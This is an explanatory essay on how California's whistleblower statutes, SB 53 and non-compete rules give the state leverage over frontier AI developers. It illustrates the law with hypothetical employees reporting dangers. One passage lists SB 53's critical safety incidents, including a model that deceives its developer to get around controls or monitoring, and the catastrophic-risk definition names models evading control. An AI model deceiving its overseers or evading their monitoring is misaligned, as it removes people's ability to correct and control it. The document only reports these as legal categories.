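# California's Whistleblower and Non-Compete Laws as Leverage over AI Developers

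## How a state can reach an AI developer through its staff

California is home to several companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Two parts of the state's employment law can affect how these companies behave. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees who report certain dangers or violations of law. Since January 2026, one of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has protected staff who work on the most serious risks of advanced AI. California also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. Both rules apply through a developer's employees rather than its sales, so they could give the state some leverage over a developer that sells little or nothing in California.

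### Customers and employees

The more familiar way for a government to bind a company is through access to customers, or market-access leverage. The government sets a condition for selling in its territory, and every seller has to meet it, wherever the seller's offices are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such condition. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of the training data behind any general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A San Francisco company with no employees in the EU has to comply or keep its model off that market.

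A government can also constrain a company through the company's employees. If an engineer in San Francisco tells a state agency that her employer is breaking the law, Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, forbids the company to fire her for it. The rule applies even if all the company's customers live in Japan, so the company would have to move the job out of California to avoid it. This is workforce leverage, a term that also covers pressure employees exert themselves by speaking out or leaving for a rival.

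A developer that withdraws from a market to escape its rules loses revenue, while one that moves its research out of a state may lose researchers who are hard to replace. Fortune (2026) reported that only a relatively small group of people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, the most capable models of the day. But workforce leverage is less direct than market leverage. The European rule requires a developer to publish certain information, whereas Section 1102.5 only bars it from punishing whistleblowers. That protection affects the company's models only if someone speaks up and someone else acts on the information.

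### The employment law involved

*Employment at will* is the default in California and almost every other US state. Either the employer or the employee may end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid.

*Retaliation*, one of those forbidden reasons, means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for an act that the law protects. Since an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone at will, a retaliation dispute often depends on proving the employer's real reason.

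*Whistleblower law* prohibits retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. Each statute sets out what an employee may report and to whom, and a report that meets those terms is a protected disclosure. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that section 1102.5 covers reports, made to a government agency or inside the company, that an employer has violated any federal, state or local law. Some other statutes also cover dangers that break no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which applies to many federal employees, protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

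A *non-disclosure agreement* is a promise to keep an employer's information confidential. A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise the employer. It can restrict more speech, because it can cover true criticism based entirely on public facts. Companies ask for such promises when they hire people, and sometimes again when people leave.

A *non-compete agreement* is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. Most US states enforce these agreements if their length and scope are reasonable, but California treats nearly all of them as void.

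A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI developer's trade secrets might include a training method or a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output). A researcher in California may join a rival immediately but may not bring the old employer's trade secrets.

### Where the researchers work

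How far a state can reach a developer through its staff depends on where they work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, lists the company's principal offices in San Francisco. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, but that matters much more for shareholders and boards than for employees. In January, SFist (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at 2,500 worldwide, including 1,300 locally, a little over half.

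Anthropic is growing quickly outside California. *Billionaires warned New York would scare off business* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company had fewer than 500 people in New York at the start of the year and expected more than 1,000 by the end of it, with research jobs among the openings. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) counted more than 200 staff in London in April, and Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reported in November that the company had leased space for about 150 in Zurich. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed an engineering post on the safeguards team that was open in either San Francisco or New York. Work on the risks most central to whistleblower law could therefore fall inside or outside California depending on where the person hired chose to live.

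OpenAI also has its headquarters in San Francisco. In February 2026 it announced that London, where it then had only about 30 researchers, would become its largest research hub outside that headquarters, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Two months later it had around 200 employees in London across all roles, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts the planned office's capacity at 544.

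xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has its headquarters in Palo Alto. Exa's *xAI Headquarters & Office Locations*, a business directory, also lists offices in Seattle and London and a computing and engineering site in Memphis. Meta's headquarters are in Menlo Park, and it too has a London office.

Google DeepMind differs from the other developers in having its headquarters in London, though its parent company is Californian. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* puts DeepMind's British workforce at around 2,000. *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, a page from the workforce data seller Revelio Labs, puts the total staff at roughly 4,000, with 56% in North America and only about 26% in Northern Europe. That would leave at most about 1,000 people in Britain, half of City AM's number, so at least one count is wrong or the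 two define DeepMind differently. Neither source gives a separate figure for California.

None of these sources counts researchers by state, and their totals include sales, policy and support staff. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) reports that California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% in Texas, but this covers all AI jobs, few of which involve training a frontier model. The locations of the developers' headquarters and the demand for offices are better evidence. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI firms account for 46% of the demand for technology offices in the United States, a quarter of it in one San Francisco district. It seems safe to say that OpenAI and Anthropic do the largest part of their research in California,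 though that may change. *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI firms leased 565,000 square feet of offices in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

### What a safety framework is, and who can check it

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and in one of several listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control. The law requires a framework from every large frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations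 and has annual revenue above $500 million.

The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must address. They include the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its measures to reduce that risk, how it decides whether to release a model, and the precautions it takes when its own staff use the model.

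A developer's framework might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above some threshold. Outsiders can read that promise and, on release day, the developer's own report of its tests and results. They cannot see whether the tested version was the one that went on sale, whether the team got the three weeks it had asked for or only four days, or whether someone moved the threshold after seeing the score. The developer may also black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. A model used internally is even harder to check, since there may be nobody outside the company who has used it. For such models, the developer sends summaries of its own risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

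Independent testing fills some of the gap. It can show that a model is dangerous, but not what the company knew or which steps it skipped. Developers have also discouraged it. Bommasani and colleagues point to terms of service that often prohibit safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Developers' own disclosures were patchy before SB 53. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on what they made public, and the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. Even a score of 100% would not have shown that a company did what it had published.

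The people who ran the test know the answers to most of these questions. They may know only their own part of the company, and they can misjudge what they see, but they are the only source outside management for many facts about how a developer applies its own rules. SB 53 has made what they know more valuable. A large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the state's Attorney General, who enforces the penalty, first has to find out about the violation.

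### From the open letter to SB 53

AI employees made this argument on June 4, 2024, shortly after press reports about the exit agreements that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies hold much non-public information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. They argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

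Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. According to Time, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. They called on the companies to make no agreements that bar risk-related criticism, to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. They accepted that trade secrets deserved protection.

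California's legislature, meanwhile, tried to regulate the developers directly. SB 1047, which it passed that summer, would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state board overseeing them. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in California whose models passed its thresholds for cost and computing power, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. One of the loudest objections, however, was about the workforce. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters.

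Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and did so regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and did not dispute the state's right to act. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and attributed this partly to its workforce. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator behind the bill, replied in a statement on the California State Senate's website that the industry's voluntary commitments are not enforceable.

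Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern such models. The resulting California Report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) treats whistleblower protection as one of several ways to check what developers disclose, and sets out the choices a legislature would face. Protecting contractors as well as employees would bring more to light but oblige companies to build more reporting channels. Whistleblowers could report to a company's board or to a government office. Legislators would also have to decide what people may report. For example, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking a plain risk without breaking any law, so the California Report suggests that legislators consider protecting more than reports of illegality. It deliberately leaves aside enforcement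 and non-disclosure agreements.

Bullock and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, criticised a draft of this part. They said its wording could be read to mean that a dangerous act should count only if it also broke company policy, and that a law written that way would reward companies for having weak policies. They also said the draft left out section 1102.5, so readers could not tell what a new law would add. Both criticisms look right, but the final version of the whistleblower section kept the phrase about company policies and still does not mention section 1102.5.

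SB 53, also Wiener's bill, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Governor's Office presented it as building on the report's recommendations. The act requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law.

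The statute both imposes duties on developers and protects their staff, but its text alone does not settle whether a developer would find the duties or the protections harder to escape. A company could stop offering a model to Californians and keep its laboratory in San Francisco, or keep its Californian customers and hire its next thousand researchers in New York and London. It is unclear how much of California's influence over these companies comes from its workforce and how much from its market.

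## What California law protects when an employee reports a danger

Two California statutes can protect an employee of an AI developer who reports a danger. Labor Code section 1102.5 applies in every industry, but only to reports that someone has broken the law. Sections 1107 to 1107.2, which SB 53 added, also cover reports of some dangers where no one has broken the law, though they protect only staff who work on the most serious risks.

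### Reports that someone has broken the law

The legislature passed section 1102.5 in 1984 to protect employees who report violations to the government. Justice Liu traces its expansion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a California Supreme Court decision. In 2003, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, legislators extended it to employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts. They waited until 2013 to add reports that employees of private companies make to their own employer.

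The latest text of the law, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects an employee who takes her information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. It also protects her if she gives evidence to a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. The law does not list journalists, campaign groups or outside researchers.

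The information an employee reports must concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. Reports of unpaid wages or securities fraud qualify, but a report of a dangerous product qualifies only if a law forbids what the company is doing with it.

The section also prohibits an employer from punishing an employee because it suspects that she has reported something or is about to, or because a member of her family has reported something. Employees whose job includes reporting violations, such as compliance officers, have the same protection.

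An employee is protected if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a violation, even if she is wrong. CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025) describes how a California appeal court applied this standard in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*. Manuel Contreras thought his employer was breaking the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. An official at the Labor Commissioner's Office told him that this might be so and pointed him to a page of guidance. He brought the guidance to work, pressed the point and lost his job. He had misread the Act, which forbids unequal pay based on gender, race or ethnicity, and none of these explained the difference in his case. The court still held that a jury could find his belief reasonable.

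An employee is protected only if her belief is objectively reasonable and she can point to a law that exists, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly concludes that her company missed a reporting deadline in SB 53 is therefore still protected. She probably isn't protected if she reports that the company broke a ban on dangerous models, because SB 53 contains no such ban.

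Section 1102.5 also protects a report when the recipient already knows about the violation. In the *Kolla's* case, a nightclub owner fired a bartender who complained to him that he had not paid her for three shifts. The lower court held that she had "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew, but the Supreme Court disagreed. This should matter in an AI company, where an employee worried about a skipped safety test would often begin by telling the manager who skipped it.

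### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 goes further for a smaller group. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death, injury or damage to property results
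- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53. She may also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if it has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, as under section 1102.5.

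If the danger an employee reports breaks no law, it must meet the definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the name suggests. A single incident must be able to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in the value of shares. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

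According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition excludes the risk that a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, however large the attack, and may also exclude the risk from a model that might kill hundreds of people through separate events at different times. An employee deciding whether to speak up has to estimate the size of a harm that has not happened, and the Institute fears that this will keep people quiet. The reasonable cause standard eases the problem because she does not have to prove that 51 people would die, though she does need some basis for believing it.

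SB 53 also has its own list of who can receive reports: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a violation of law to the Office, because it is a government agency, but she has no clear protection if she tells it about a danger that breaks no law.

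Guides for lawyers can blur this difference. For example, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026) lists helping with an investigation among the acts for which an employer may not punish a covered employee. But section 1107.1 does not mention investigations. That protection comes from section 1102.5, so it applies only if the employee reasonably believes that her information shows a violation.

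### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Section 1102.5 mentions rules, regulations and policies but not contracts. Including contracts addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements kept AI employees quiet. Because the ban covers enforcing contracts as well as making them, it should also apply to agreements employees signed before 2026. A developer may still hold an employee to a promise not to talk to journalists. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, so it is less clear how much the ban helps someone who has already left.

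The same sentence bans retaliation, but it is clumsily drafted. Read literally, it forbids a rule, policy or contract that "retaliates against" a covered employee, which might not include a single dismissal. A court is unlikely to read it so narrowly. Later parts of the section set out who must prove what in a lawsuit over an action against an employee, and they would make little sense if the ban applied only to rules, policies and contracts. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally.

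Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can either keep a notice posted in each workplace and give new and remote employees an equivalent notice, or send every covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it.

A large frontier developer must also provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. A concern that a middle manager might have withheld should therefore reach the board within about three months.

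The public does not always know which companies have to do this. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

The act does not say what makes a reporting process reasonable, so a company could have its own lawyers run it, even though their duty is to the company. The act also does not forbid the company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. If only a dozen people worked on a test, management may be able to guess.

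The law also allows employees to make some reports through the channel without protecting them from retaliation, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that her information shows a danger or violation. To sue for retaliation under section 1107.1, she also needs reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose an evaluator sincerely misreads test results and files an anonymous report, and her manager works out who wrote it. If a court finds that no reasonable evaluator would have read the results that way, she was entitled to use the channel but has no claim under section 1107.1 when the company fires her.

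### How the two statutes fit together

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of illegality, so it covers more whenever the legislature makes something illegal. SB 53 expanded that coverage by imposing safety rules on frontier AI developers. A large frontier developer must now comply with its own published safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

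In 2026, a large frontier developer violates a state statute if it skips a test that it promised in its framework. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened, including a recruiter or an accountant, can report it under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered employees. In 2024, a company that skipped a test promised in a voluntary safety policy might have broken no law, and an employee who told the state might have had no protection.

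The Institute for Law & AI considers this widening of what employees can report the act's major success, and lists other duties whose violation any employee can now report. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must publish a report when they release a new model. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who reports a missed deadline will usually have to describe the incident or change itself, so the government learns about that too.

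For employees outside the covered group, however, protection depends partly on what the company chose to promise. If its framework commits to three weeks of testing by a named team and the team gets four days, employees have something definite to report. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", there may be nothing to report, even if the work was rushed. Bullock and Arnold warned that tying protection to company policies would reward companies for weak ones, and the same incentive exists here. It affects covered employees less because they can report the danger directly.

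### Proving retaliation

Because a retaliation case so often comes down to the employer's real reason, much depends on who has to prove it.

Justice Kruger (2022), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, settled the method for deciding claims under section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG through Lowe's shops. By his account, his supervisor told him to deliberately tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended firing Lawson for missing his performance goals, and PPG fired him.

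A federal trial court rejected Lawson's claim using a test from discrimination law, named after the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. Under that test, the employee first presents basic evidence of retaliation. The employer then offers a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must show that the reason was a pretext. Lawson had missed sales targets and scored badly in reviews, so he could not show that PPG had invented its reason.

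The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test, because the legislature had set a different one in section 1102.6 in 2003. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never made the report. A genuine performance problem no longer defeats the claim at the first step, since a decision can have several causes. SB 53 uses almost the same words in section 1107.1(g).

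If the employer proves that it would have fired the employee anyway, the whole claim fails. The California Court of Appeal held this in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, where a jury found that an employee's reports had contributed to his dismissal but that the department would have fired him without them (Oncidi, 2024). The court denied him both a declaration that the department had broken the law and his legal fees. In 2025 the court reached a similar result on fees in a case against Los Angeles County, where the employee had proved retaliation but obtained no relief. An employee who proves that her report contributed to her dismissal may therefore still have to pay her own lawyers.

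A separate bill, SB 497, has made the first step easier since January 2024. It amended section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which forbids retaliation for many protected acts, including those in section 1102.5. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) explains that the employee then has to show only that the employer knew about the act and took action against her. The bill's author told the committee that just over 90% of retaliation claims before the Labor Commissioner had ended in dismissal, largely because employees could not get evidence of the employer's motive. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that courts already took timing into account.

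It is unclear how this presumption fits with *Lawson*. The committee's analysis and Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* both describe a sequence in which the employer gives a legitimate reason and the employee must then show that it is a pretext, which is very close to the test *Lawson* rejected for whistleblowers. It would make more sense for the presumption to replace proof that the report was a contributing factor, after which the employer would still need clear and convincing evidence. Parts of the committee's analysis support that view.

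It is also unclear whether the presumption applies to employees who rely on SB 53 alone. Section 98.6 refers to Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, which contains section 1102.5, while SB 53 put its protections in a new Chapter 5.1. But section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights", which the committee read as any rights under the Labor Code. An evaluator whose employer fires her a month after she reports a danger that breaks no law therefore has a fair argument that the presumption applies, though the legislature could have made this clear with a few words.

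### What an employee can win

The quickest remedy is an injunction, a court order that could, for example, keep an employee in her job while her case continues. Under section 1107.1, in effect since January 2026 according to FindLaw, the employee has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to her. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim. According to the Institute for Law & AI, employees who sue under section 1102.5 can also seek injunctions.

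The civil penalty is small. An employer that violates section 1102.5 owes up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which since SB 497 goes to the employee instead of the state. A company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer takes in $500 million a year, or $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. Other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can seek that larger penalty. It applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of the framework, but not to retaliation. A developer that faces a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing a false account of its safety tests therefore risks only another $10,000 in civil penalties by firing the engineer who exposed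 it.

Even the $10,000 penalty is less certain when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, because section 1107.1 specifies none. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that the ordinary Labor Code penalty applies. The most likely basis for a penalty is section 98.6, which has its own $10,000 penalty but raises the same question about Chapter 5.1.

A private lawsuit can cost the company much more. *Lawson* confirms that an employee who suffers retaliation prohibited by section 1102.5 may sue for damages, and section 98.6 provides for reinstatement and lost wages and benefits. A court may also order the employer to pay a successful employee's legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. Contreras, who worked for a produce company, won a jury verdict of more than $182,000, according to the National Law Review. An AI researcher earns far more, so her losses could be many times larger,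 especially if they included shares she gave up when she left.

None of this would strain the finances of a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit can also force a developer to hand over internal documents and explain its safety decisions under oath, unless the employment contract sends disputes to private arbitration. A developer would probably worry more about this disclosure and testimony than about the penalty.

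### Points the text leaves open

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI describes a narrow reading, under which the term means only the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risks. It also describes a broad reading that includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

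The text favours something close to the broad reading. The Labor Code sections cover a theft of weights that damages only property, whereas the part of SB 53 that governs companies' own incident reports requires death or bodily injury. Protecting weights is also an ordinary part of a security engineer's job. In *Kolla's*, the Supreme Court repeated that courts should construe the Labor Code liberally to protect employees. But the legislature wrote "responsible for", and those words have to exclude some employees. They would be hard to apply to an engineer who works on billing or app design. A developer that sends written notices every year has to decide who qualifies, unless it sends them to everyone.

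The term "federal authority" is also undefined. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt whether it includes a member of Congress. The answer matters most when the danger is legal. An employee who testifies at a congressional hearing about a violation of law can argue that section 1102.5 protects her, because it covers testimony to "any public body" holding a hearing. But if she testifies that a model is dangerous but legal, she has to rely on SB 53, and her protection depends on whether Congress counts as a federal authority. Tech Policy Press also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This seems to matter little, since the federal Attorney General would be a federal authority in any case.

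Trade secrets are a more practical worry, because section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates their confidentiality. Evidence about a model's dangers might include unpublished test results or details of how the model was trained, and a developer could call much of this a trade secret. The developer could then argue that it fired an employee for handing over documents and not for her complaint. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, which gives the employees it covers an advantage.

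Under the federal statute in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and one that fails to tell an employee cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her. The immunity does not by itself stop a company from firing the employee.

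The federal immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. If a covered employee gives the Attorney General trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects her from retaliation, but she probably has no federal immunity. If her employer sued her for disclosing them, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation. Until a court rules on that, a careful employee would describe the danger without handing over documents, or look for a violation of SB 53 to report alongside it.

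### Five people in San Francisco

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has an unreleased model that can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The company has followed its framework, which allows it to keep using such a model internally, and has sent the state the summaries that SB 53 requires. It has broken no law, but five people who work there are worried.

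Suppose Ruth tests an AI company's models for biological risks. She writes to the Attorney General that the company's security is too weak for one of its models, and that an outsider who stole the model could use it to kill thousands of people. SB 53 protects her, even though the company is acting legally, because assessing this kind of risk is her job, the law covers reports to the Attorney General, and she has test results to support her belief. If the company dismisses her and she shows that her letter contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

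Omar, a product engineer on the company's phone app, has seen the same results on an internal message board and sends the Attorney General the same letter. He probably has no protection. Section 1102.5 does not help him because he is not reporting a violation, nor does SB 53, because he has no responsibility for critical safety incidents. His best hope is to show that he reasonably believed the company had broken a particular law, as Contreras did. Writing only that the model is dangerous would not show that.

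Helen is an engineer who maintains the company's test computers. The company is already selling a different model, and announced that it had tested the final version for three weeks, as its framework requires. Helen's logs show four days of tests on an earlier version. She tells the Attorney General that the announcement was false. Section 1102.5 protects her, whether or not she is a covered employee, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance with a framework. She would also be protected if she told only her manager, even if he had written the announcement. If another team ran the missing tests on other machines, she is still protected as long as her mistake was reasonable. She should be careful about attaching the logs, because the company may call them trade secrets.

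Diego, an independent contractor, tests a company's models before release by trying to make them produce dangerous answers. He reports to the Attorney General that the company ignored his findings and then publicly misrepresented them. He has reported a violation, but he is not an employee. A plaintiff suing under section 1102.5 must first prove that the defendant was his employer, according to the state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023). The company can end Diego's contract, and to sue under section 1102.5 he would have to argue that he was really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this argument might succeed for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts.

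Diego would be better protected if a staffing agency employed him. Section 1102.5 also treats some companies that use an agency's workers as employers, so it might bar the developer from punishing him for reporting a violation. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent rule for reports of lawful dangers. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers contractors, so Diego could give the Attorney General confidential details of the violation without incurring liability for disclosing them, though he might still lose the work. An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors who reported risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed that protection before the bill passed.

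Frank does the same job as Ruth. He does not trust the government to understand the problem, so he sends the virus results to a private group that studies AI safety. He is a covered employee with good reason to be worried, but neither statute protects him because a private group is not a permitted recipient. The company can fire him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and may be able to sue him for disclosing trade secrets.

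If Frank then sends the same results to the Attorney General, the law protects that second report, but he may still lose his job. The company could argue that it would have fired him for the first disclosure alone. If it proves this by clear and convincing evidence, it has a complete defence, even if managers were also angry that he had gone to the state.

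## Whether a state's hold on a developer lies in its staff or its sales

California's employment law protects Ruth and Helen wherever their employer's customers live. If the state instead set conditions on selling there, those conditions would apply to the employer wherever the two women worked. The largest developers have both staff and customers in California, so the state could use either as leverage, and there are serious arguments for each being the stronger.

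### The case for the workforce

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that a state's best hold on an AI developer is the developer's workforce, though parts of one exist. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers deliberately disclose most of what outsiders learn about their practices, by choice or because a rule requires it. Employees who speak up are an exception. The 2024 open letter, written by insiders, made much the same point. The remaining steps of the argument, about how hard staff are to replace and models that have no customers, are a reconstruction.

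A regulator with power only over sales depends on the seller for information. Bommasani and colleagues describe how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding how to respond to their products. Both industries sold those products openly everywhere, but outsiders could not learn from the sales what was in the companies' files. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. The comparison holds as long as a company can know more about its product than its customers and regulators do, and the developer of a frontier model clearly can.

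Customers may also be easier to give up than staff. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022) reports that Californians accounted for roughly one-eighth of US consumer spending in 2020. If a developer earned half its revenue in the United States and Californians bought its models in that proportion, leaving the Californian market would cost it about 6% of its revenue. The true figure could well be higher, because so many technology companies are in the state. Still, the developer could block Californian users within days, whereas replacing its researchers would take longer, and a little over half of Anthropic's staff worked in the state in January 2026.

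The argument is strongest for a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model might write the company's code or run its experiments for months before it goes on sale, if it ever does. A condition on sales has no effect until the company sells the model, but people still have to train it, test it and work alongside it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an international expert panel, which found it very uncertain how developers' internal use of AI could affect the speed of further AI development. If internal use does speed up development, the most important models may be ones that customers cannot use.

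### The case for the market

David Vogel, a retired professor at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term *California effect* for the way strict Californian standards spread to other places. He told Ma and Woods that cars are the prime example. Los Angeles had severe smog in the 1970s, and Congress allowed California to set stricter emission limits than the federal ones. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in the state, and building every car to the Californian standard could be simpler than making two versions. German manufacturers sold so many cars in California that they pressed European regulators to adopt similar limits.

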